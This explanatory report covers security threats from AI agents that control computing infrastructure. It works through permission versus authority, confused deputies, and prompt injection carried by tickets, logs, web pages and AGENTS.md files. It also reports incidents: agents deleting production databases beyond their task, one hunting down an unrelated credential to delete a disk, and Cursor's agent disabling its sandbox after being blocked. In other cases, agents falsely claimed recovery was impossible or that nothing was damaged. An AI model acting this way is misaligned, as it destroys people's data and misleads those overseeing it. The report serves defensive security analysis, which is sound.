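# Security threats from AI systems with autonomy over computing infrastructure

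## Agents, authority and the sources of harm

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. With the right access, an agent can restart a server, where a chatbot could only explain how. Companies now let agents edit source code, repair servers and manage accounts with cloud providers (firms that rent out computing power and storage), often for long stretches without anyone approving the individual steps. The security threats from agents are the ways they can damage or take control of computing systems, whether or not an attacker is involved. Security specialists have decades of experience with programs that have too much access or have been sabotaged, but less with programs whose next action no programmer specified in advance.

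### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot do anything to a server by itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the text into actions. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools.

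The harness sends the model a goal, a list of tools and the material for the task. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which names the next tool. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

A company that sells through a website might install a maintenance agent that reads support tickets from customers and staff, changes settings on the company's servers, and holds a credential for its cloud account. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. When a ticket arrives about a slow checkout page, the model requests the server's load figures on the first turn of the loop. On the second, it sends the harness a request to raise a memory limit. The page is still slow,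 so the model requests another server. The harness attaches the credential to that request and sends it to the cloud provider, whose system checks the credential and starts the machine, as it would if an engineer had made the request.

Real agents have more parts than this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber-security agencies from five countries, lists stored memory, outside data sources and triggers (conditions that start an agent without anyone asking). Some agents also start sub-agents for parts of a job. The goal can be as loose as "minimise downtime for this server", which does not specify the actions an agent should take to achieve it.

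The main security weakness in the loop is that instructions and material both reach the model as text. A principal is a person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action is taken, and a well-designed agent would rank its principals. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual ranking as developer, then operator, then user, with the environment (web pages, files and tool results) at the bottom. Most agents do not enforce this ranking. The harness typically feeds tool results back to the model without marking how far to trust them, and Chu traces every attack on the tool layer in the surveyed literature to this failure. "Every" may be too strong, since a single author classified the attacks, but the example shows how the failure can occur, because a stranger's ticket and the operator's orders arrive in one stream of text.

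### Permission and authority

Suppose a company forbids its maintenance agent to read the customer database but allows it to change the settings of the nightly backup program. The backup program has permission to read the database, and it writes its copies wherever its settings specify. The agent can therefore gain access to customer records by having the backups written to a location it can read.

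Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, drew this distinction for ordinary programs. Permission, in their definition, covers the actions a program may perform on objects it can directly access. Authority covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted interactions with other programs. Their illustration has two programs, which they name Alice and Bob. Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice may send messages to Bob, and if she sends him copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file. Neither of them has broken a rule. (Usage varies a little: *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) keeps "authority" for the indirect part alone. The wider sense is the more useful one here, since a victim hardly cares which route the damage took.)

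Authority is much harder to measure than permission. An administrator can read current permissions off a list of access rights, but finding out what a program can bring about also requires knowing how every other program along the way behaves. Miller and Shapiro describe a cautious shortcut: ignore behaviour, assume that any program might pass on anything it can reach, and trace the connections. Anything a program cannot reach under this assumption is reliably outside its authority, while the rest may be within it. Knowing how particular programs behave then rules out some of the remaining possibilities. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and such bounds.

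Agents make it difficult to narrow the estimate of authority. An engineer can read the backup program's code and establish that it only copies files, but nobody can yet establish from a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, which tool calls it will request next month. The prudent estimate of authority for any path that runs through an agent is therefore close to everything the agent can reach.

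How much an agent can reach depends on how people give it access. Miller and Shapiro complained that a game of Solitaire, which needs a window and perhaps one file for saved games, ran on the operating systems of the day with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email without breaking any rule. They contrasted two ways of copying a file. In one, the copying program receives the *names* of two files, and it needs access to all the user's files so that it can open whichever ones the user names. In the other, the user's shell opens the two files and gives the program access only to those. An agent that logs in as an employee, like the first program, has access to all of that user's files. Security engineers have an old rule against this, the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the rights its job requires. Miller and Shapiro point out that the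 rule could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous.

What people have allowed an AI system to do can also differ from what the technology lets it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes a system's permissions from its affordances, meaning its technical access. A system may be able to reach a social media site but lack permission to post there, or have permission but no connection to the site. The maintenance agent's scope, meaning the systems and actions that a task was meant to involve, is usually defined only in the ticket and in the staff's understanding of the task. If the company's written policy forbids deleting backups but the cloud credential allows it, the cloud provider's system will allow the deletion.

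Experts in the field consider this work unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what AI security most needs. Frameworks for granting and auditing agents' permissions ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that would profit from such frameworks.

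### Boundaries and the people who cross them

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A *trust boundary* is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted part, and so should be checked. The maintenance agent involves at least two trust boundaries, one where tickets from the public enter the model's text and one where requests from the harness enter the cloud account. *Privilege escalation* means gaining rights beyond those one started with. *Lateral movement* means using access to one system to get into others connected to it.

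The six agencies' guidance describes a hypothetical case similar to the running example. An agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another firm, grants it broad access when the system starts, and never reviews that access. An attacker takes over the component. The agent still relies on stored approvals, so it can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the agents are poorly isolated from one another, the attacker moves laterally to those that handle billing and refunds.

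A *threat model* sets out in advance who might cause harm and what they could use to do it. Chu's threat model describes an adversary by position (a stranger, a user with limited rights, a supplier of components), knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence, from a single attempt to a long campaign. A stranger who files one malicious ticket and sees only the replies would rank low on most of these. All four characteristics describe an adversary, but the maintenance agent can also do harm when no adversary is involved.

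### Five histories of one deletion

One morning the company's firewall logs, which record the network traffic allowed and blocked, are missing. The cloud account's records show that the maintenance agent deleted them.

The agent may have picked the wrong folder by mistake when a ticket asked it to clear old files from a full disk. The six agencies describe misread intent as a common risk when tasks are ambiguous.

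The harm could also have come from an outsider with no account on any of the servers, who filed a ticket containing text that the model followed as an instruction. This technique is called prompt injection. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its own authority in this way for someone who lacks it.

A harmful request can also come from an employee. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group tells an update agent to apply a security patch on all machines and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both and nothing checks who is asking. This employee is an insider, meaning someone who causes harm using access that the organisation legitimately gave them.

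In the fourth history, the agent exceeded its task. The operator told it to keep the shop running, the logs were slowing a server down, and deleting them fixed the problem. Nobody asked for the deletion, openly or covertly, and the model did not mistake one folder for another. The agencies give the example of an agent that must maximise uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported a small real case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, and according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) it could not undo this.

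Finally, someone may have tampered with the model or with a component before the company installed it, so that the agent deletes logs whenever a chosen phrase appears. The ticket that contained the phrase may have come from a customer with a genuine complaint.

An investigator who has only the cloud account's records sees a valid credential and a permitted deletion in all five cases, but the remedies have little in common. Dismissing the employee does not fix a tampered model, and a filter for suspicious tickets will not stop an agent that deletes logs to preserve uptime. NIST's notice divides the risks specific to AI models more coarsely, into hostile data (in training or in use), deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that still behave harmfully. The last group includes both agents that make mistakes and agents that exceed their task, and there is no separate category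 for the malicious employee. The notice also excludes attackers who run their own agents against other people's systems, even when the victims have never installed an agent.

### What autonomy changes

The company could run the same model and have an engineer approve every tool call. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, separately from the model's capability. Removing this approval step is meant to save time, but it also changes the security problem in several ways.

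Speed adds to the danger because an agent can make its next request within seconds, while people are slow to notice a problem. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports a survey by Delinea, which sells identity-security software. In the survey, fewer than one in five organisations caught their latest case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening, and detection often took a day or longer. Cancelling the agent's credential may not stop it immediately, since some organisations need more time to close a session that is already running.

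Agents can also keep their access after they are no longer in use. In the same survey, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when its session ended. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes dormant agents that keep their credentials. Chu describes a subtler form of persistence, in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and affects an unrelated session weeks later, so neither session looks odd on its own.

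A company that wants more maintenance done can start a hundred instances of its agent in an afternoon. All of them will share any weakness in the model, so a maintenance ticket that deceives one will probably deceive most. Agents can also act together. The evaluation organisation METR counted about 700 of them in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The hardest change to handle is that harm can come from a chain of steps that the rules individually allow. The maintenance agent may redirect backups to a different storage area. It may also open a storage area to an outside supplier who needs diagnostic files. An administrator who reviewed these permissions separately would have reason to approve both, but if the agent sends backups to the area it has opened, the supplier can get the customer database. Human attackers also build such chains, and badly written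 scripts can create them by accident. An agent, however, puts the chain together as it works, after the review is over. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey by Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, in which 77% of respondents said that their agents chain actions across tools and other agents in sequences no single team designed in advance.

Specialists disagree about how new these threats are. The six agencies say that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within existing frameworks. Chu argues that some of the threats, including the delayed corruption of memory, have no direct counterpart in traditional software. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the agencies also concede that controls built for human users do not always work for agents.

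### How much access agents hold in 2026

The best first-hand evidence on how agents are used comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with the programming interface through which other firms build on its models. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls*, about half of the tool calls through the public interface were for software engineering, and Claude Code's longest stretches of unattended work had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. These figures date from February and cover one company's products. They show agents working on code, which is close to infrastructure, but do not count the credentials those agents hold.

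Most of the evidence on agents' credentials comes from security vendors. One of them, Nudge Security, measured what its customers' systems contain, which is more reliable than a survey. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026), the median organisation with any agents had seven, and many of them ran on the access of the employee who set them up. An agent built by a sales manager can reach whatever that manager can reach, and the logs record its actions under the manager's name.

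Surveys show a similar pattern. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on their APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) and that four in ten have yet to work out how those agents log in. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human approval, while 49% can audit every action. These figures depend on who ran the survey and how it defined an agent, and none is specific to agents that, like the one in the example, have access to servers and a cloud account. Delinea's survey comes closest. It found that, of all the systems it asked about, enforcement at the moment an agent acts was weakest in the pipelines that build and release software and in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their server programs.

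## Damage without an attacker

An operational failure happens when an agent with permission to act does something destructive and nobody involved is hostile, as when a maintenance agent clears the wrong folder. Cyera, a firm that sells data-security products, counted such failures in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera's researchers went through 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies. In 188 of them, a company's own agent did harm without any break-in or malicious employee. The researchers recorded actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the reports do not show how often agents worked without incident, and people are more likely to post about a wiped database than about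 an agent that worked normally.

The individual cases have three main causes. The agent may act on a wrong belief about the system, such as that live files are test files. It may interpret an instruction more broadly than the person intended. It may also have more authority than the task needed, which never starts a deletion by itself but determines how much the agent can destroy when it makes either of the other two mistakes.

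### Wrong beliefs and loose readings

A developer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to make eleven repairs to some tools for analysing stock-option prices, and the first ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test area, a copy of the files where changes could do no harm. But 614 of the folders involved were junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but link to another location on the computer, in this case the developer's live work. When the agent emptied the test area, it followed these links. It deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds, along with about 7,300 that were meant to be removed, according to the developer's Reddit post, as reported in Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026). It also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files and would normally have been used to restore them. The repository still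 listed thousands of file names, but some of the stored contents were gone.

In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, Antipov (2026) reports a similar confusion, in which an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database (the live one a business depends on) for a test database. Backups saved only part of the data.

An agent's wrong belief can also persist after the damage is done. In October 2026 a Windows user reported that he had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition, and that a sub-agent had then tried to delete temporary files. Its command contained an error and began deleting his personal files and projects. According to CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026), the user tried to stop the operation and was told it had stopped, but the deletion continued, lasting about 50 minutes in all.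 Claude Code then checked that the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed, and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders were empty. The user lost most of 116 gigabytes.

Loose readings are harder to establish, because someone has to judge what the instruction meant. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a service that shows customers their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. This account comes from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Deleting and recreating an environment is a good repair for a test system that nobody is using. The exact instructions are not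 public, but the engineers presumably did not want a repair that took the service down.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access rights), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it. Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation more than its facts. It calls the interruption brief but gives no duration, and it does not mention the agent's plan. Both sides agree that the agent had too much authority. The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them, and that nobody required the usual second approval. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and it has since made peer review mandatory for access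 to production.

The accounts conflict over a second outage. In its public reply, Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS. But in an earlier comment to the newspaper, it referred to "both instances" and said the second had no impact on a customer-facing AWS service.

In the best-known early case, an agent had excess authority because the preview and live versions of an app shared a single database. In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it, had deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. SaaStr said it had never occurred to it that the two versions shared a database. The agent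 needed database access to do its work, so it had access to the live data. After some queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

SaaStr had warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. These warnings were only text in the conversation, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent then said that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and SaaStr recovered its data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but SaaStr's own account also includes a more mundane explanation, that the agent had no access to that documentation. Replit now gives its agent a read-only copy of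 the production database.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The most fully documented case is the deletion at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder of PocketOS and the cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts. Each had an interest in how the incident was presented, but they agree on most of the sequence of events.

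The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, when it encountered a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk in the cloud. To do so, it looked for another credential and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that credential to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the company's account. One request to Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

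The volume's own backups disappeared with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site, and says that PocketOS has all its data back.

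This incident had all three causes. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed a deletion in staging would affect only staging. It went beyond a routine job by removing a disk, which nobody had asked it to do. And a credential meant for web domains could also delete a database.

### Who was to blame

The case against the model is strong at first sight. The agent ran a destructive command that no user had requested, which both Cursor's standing instructions and the project's own rules prohibited. It should have stopped and asked. The agent's written confession, which Crane emphasizes, adds little to this case. A language model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible account from the record in front of it, and this record already contained the deletion and the rules the agent listed as broken.

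Others blamed the user. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer replying to sungkhum thought that people who kept their production key out of random files should be fine. Information Age reports that critics on social media thought PocketOS had allowed the agent too much access. Crane replied to them, "Didn't give it access, it found it." That is a fair description of what happened, but it is a poor defence because, under Miller and Shapiro's definition, a credential that an agent can read is part of the agent's authority, whether or not anyone meant to hand it over.

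Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* notes that Crane himself blames Railway more than Cursor. He says nobody could restrict a Railway credential by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts him. According to Railway, a credential could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, down to a single environment, and PocketOS had the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating credentials did not make the choice obvious. Crane therefore seems wrong about environments and projects, but he has a point about operations, because none of those three levels separates permission to change a web domain from permission to delete a disk.

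Changing one factor at a time helps test these claims. A more cautious model would not have deleted the data that Friday, but the credential would still have been on the disk, where another agent or a badly written script could have used it. A credential restricted to staging would have blocked the deletion of production data. One restricted to production probably would not have, and Crane may well have needed production access, since he used the credential for the domains of PocketOS's services.

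When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the person could cancel it during that time. Railway carried out requests from programs immediately. If the same delay had applied to programs, the same agent could have made the same mistake with the same credential, but PocketOS would have had an interruption and could have cancelled the deletion. Railway has since added the delay for requests from programs.

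So the agent caused the deletion, and Railway's settings turned it into a crisis. PocketOS shares some of the responsibility because it had no recent backup outside the volume. Blame is easier to assign when the deletion and the loss are considered separately, and the same separation helps in assessing Amazon's argument. Amazon is right that any tool with Kiro's access could have deleted the environment, but it does not follow that any tool or engineer would have chosen to.

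### What earlier automation had already shown

Software without AI can also cause this kind of damage. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital put new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, the new software reused a switch that still started an old, unused program on the missed server. This program no longer registered when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, it sent millions of orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

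The AWS outage of October 2025 lasted 15 hours and took ChatGPT and many other services offline. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software. Amazon's post-mortem describes two copies of a program that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One copy checked that its set of addresses was current, but then fell behind and replaced a newer set with its old one. The other copy was clearing away old sets and deleted this one, which was now in use. That left the service with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the record by hand. The program had only a few fixed rules, but it acted on incorrect information about the system, much like the agent that followed the Windows links.

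Engineers therefore already knew several of the lessons from the agent cases, such as keeping test and live systems apart, having a second person approve risky changes, and storing backups out of reach of anything that might destroy the original. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* praises the Australian fund UniSuper for storing its backups this way, which helped when its cloud provider deleted its systems.

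Two incidents don't fit Abdelwahab's suggestion that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program there too. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something.

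A more convincing difference is that agents improvise. A conventional script would have printed an error and stopped when it hit PocketOS's mismatched credential. The agent looked for a way around the error. This behaviour makes agents useful, but it also means that an agent can find and use a credential nobody has used for a year. Testing also gives less assurance for an agent than for a script, because the agent writes new commands for each job.

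Agents also give fluent but sometimes false accounts of their own work. Software has always produced wrong status messages, but they rarely convinced a user that recovery was impossible, as Replit's agent did. The users have also changed, and some have never had reason to learn the old lessons. Abdelwahab writes that many people now reach Railway through an agent, and that their experience varies much more than that of the engineers for whom the company designed its platform.

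### Error rates and the cost of an error

Suppose that the maintenance agent takes 1,000 actions a day and that one action in 100,000 is destructive. An agent this reliable would pass most tests that are practical to run. Yet it takes 365,000 actions a year, so the company should expect about 3.7 destructive events annually. If an engineer reviews every action and catches 90% of the destructive ones, about 0.4 a year get through. Assuming that errors occur independently, this review lowers the chance of at least one destructive event in a year from 97% to 31%, but the chance over five years is still 84%.

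The one-in-100,000 rate is invented, and the real rate is unknown. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Even a rise in outages would not prove that AI tools cause more mistakes, because outages could rise for other reasons. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a later Financial Times report, quotes engineers who blamed job cuts for an increase in urgent incidents, which Amazon disputes.

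The cost of each event is easier to influence than the rate. Suppose that a deletion the company cannot reverse costs $500,000, while one that it can reverse costs $2,000 in lost sales and staff time. (These figures are invented too.)

| Arrangement | Destructive events a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| No review, no undo | 3.65 | $1,825,000 |
| Review catches 90%, no undo | 0.365 | $182,500 |
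| No review, undo works 90% of the time | 3.65 | about $189,000 |
| No review, undo works 99% of the time | 3.65 | about $25,500 |

With an undo that works 99% of the time, the company has ten times as many destructive events as it would with the review, but loses about a seventh as much money. An undo that works only 90% of the time is no better than the review. Reversibility is therefore the better choice only if the undo is more reliable than a human reviewer, which seems achievable. Engineers can test a delayed deletion or a backup as often as they like. The reviewer reads 1,000 actions a day and sees a destructive one only about every 100 days, so assuming they catch 90% is optimistic.

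People also switch reviews off. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* describes how a developer, Zac Cook, lost the contents of his system drive after disabling Claude Code's permission checks so that it could work for hours without him. Daily backups restored about 98% of his data. Cyera estimates that requiring human approval for irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344 company incidents. Restricting approval to those actions is more realistic than reviewing everything. If only five of the maintenance agent's 1,000 daily actions are irreversible, an engineer can read all five carefully.

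Blast radius, the set of systems that one faulty action can damage, affects the calculation in the same way. If the company splits its data into 20 databases of equal value and the agent's credential opens only one at a time, the worst deletion costs about $25,000, even if the agent is no more careful than before. The split also limits the damage from errors that are not independent. The developer with the Windows links lost 48,218 files because of a single misunderstanding.

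The reported cases mostly fit this. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update page numbers and returned from lunch to find his syllabus and a year of lecture notes deleted. He recovered them from Dropbox, which keeps copies on its own servers, and lost an afternoon at most, though the agent's mistake was about as bad as those that ruined other people's work.

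Some actions cannot be undone. Knight Capital could not take back its trades because other firms had already bought and sold the shares. An agent that emails customer records to the wrong address or pays the wrong supplier has also changed something outside the company's control, which a backup cannot restore. Such actions have to be checked before the agent takes them.

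## An outsider borrows the agent's authority

In one of the five histories, a stranger with no account on the company's servers filed a ticket asking for the firewall logs to be deleted, and the agent used its own access to delete them. Programmers ran into the same problem in the 1970s, when a compiler at a computer-services company overwrote the company's billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

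*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into code a machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in its own directory. To let it write this file, the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory.

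The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for the directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone granted the compiler its licence. Checking for the billing file's name would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people who were entitled to write there. He concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. He called the compiler a confused deputy, a term security engineers now also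 use for hijacked agents.

Tymshare first let the compiler choose which authority to use when opening a file. If the compiler had used only the user's authority to open the debugging file, the request would have failed when the user named the billing file instead. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and the method did not extend easily beyond files. Hardy concluded that operating systems should use capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and permit its use. The user would then have needed access to the billing file, not just its name, to misdirect the compiler.

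Almost the same sequence can happen with the maintenance agent. A customer writes a ticket containing text that asks the model to send the nightly backups to a new location. The harness adds the ticket to the model's text. The model replies with a request to change the backup settings, and the harness attaches the company's credential, which corresponds to the compiler's licence. The cloud provider checks the credential and makes the change, but nobody checks whether the customer is allowed to move the backups.

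The agent is harder to secure than the compiler for two reasons. Tymshare's programmers let the user supply only a file name, whereas someone writing a ticket can request any action the agent is able to take. Tymshare's repair also depended on programmers knowing which line of code acted for whom. A model generates a tool request from all the text it is given, and nothing in the request reliably shows whether it came from the operator or the customer.

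### Instructions and data in one sequence

An outsider confuses an agent through prompt injection, as in the stranger's ticket. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Adrien Merveille of the security firm Check Point distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker talks to a chatbot until it abandons its instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email. The best-known example of injection by email is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in 2025.

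Many security engineers first compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. Older websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a database command, so a visitor could type part of a command and have the database run it. The fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix.

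A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can mark the ticket's part of that sequence as data and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside it. But the marks are themselves tokens, and the training only changes how likely the model is to follow them. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The model has to read the CV to score it, whereas a database could store it safely without interpreting the text.

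### Union and intersection

The danger of a hijacked agent depends on whose permissions apply when it acts on a ticket. Suppose the customer can view and cancel orders through the shop's website, and the agent has the access described earlier.

| Action | Customer may | Agent may | Allowed if both may (intersection) | Allowed if either may (union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View the customer's own order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
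| Cancel the customer's own order | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Raise a server's memory limit | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Redirect the nightly backups | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the customer database | No | No | No | No |

A customer who can steer the agent can use its permissions as well as their own. Combined, these permissions give the customer more authority than either list suggests. Neither the customer nor the agent may read the database, as the last row shows, but the permission in the row above lets the customer reach its data indirectly through the backups.

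David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The agent's own limits still apply, so it can do only what both it and that person are allowed to do. Under this rule, a ticket from the public could not make the agent redirect the backups, whatever the ticket contained.

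The rule would stop the agent from doing much of what the company installed it to do. A customer who reports a slow checkout page is not allowed to change memory limits, so the agent could not fix the page in response unless an employee approved the repair. The agent would also lose permissions as it read more. If an employee pasted one customer's complaint into an internal ticket, the agent would have to do the whole job with only that customer's permissions.

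The intersection rule can be too strict. Under it, Hardy's compiler could not have written its own statistics, because users had no right to alter the statistics file. It would be better to use each authority only for the purposes of whoever granted it, but a model cannot reliably identify whose purpose a request serves.

### Where the text gets in

Any text that an agent reads can carry an instruction, including text that nobody thinks of as a message. Merveille describes a company whose agents searched its security logs for signs of attack. Attackers wrote instructions in the free-text fields of web requests, which ended up in those logs. One instruction told an agent to stop recording the attackers' address for ten minutes, and a later one told it to resume. Merveille does not name the company, so the story is difficult to check.

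Web pages are a more obvious route. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which the firm Forever Security built a page with a harmless-looking button and hid a command for the agent behind it. The coding tool Cursor read the command and asked to run it, and the developer could approve with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, so the agent disabled the sandbox and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

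Legitimate companies sometimes write such text too. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese cloud provider said it would stop sending agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. It had sent them to combat abuse.

Coding agents also read tickets and code written by many people. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, warns that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, can make a coding agent fetch sensitive data using a developer's permissions. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, in which a code repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to injection and could give an attacker remote control of the machine.

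Developers put an AGENTS.md file in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever found a hostile one on a customer's computer. It was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking, though nobody knows how this one arrived. The file looked like a dull set of engineering guidelines but contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious package (ready-made code that developers add to their own). Forever's software blocked the installation.

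Vendors and researchers disagree about who should prevent such attacks. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports of a related flaw, in which a malicious project could read the rest of a developer's disk, because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman of Forever replied that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". Weizman has the better argument, because people have little chance to refuse a prompt they must accept before they can work.

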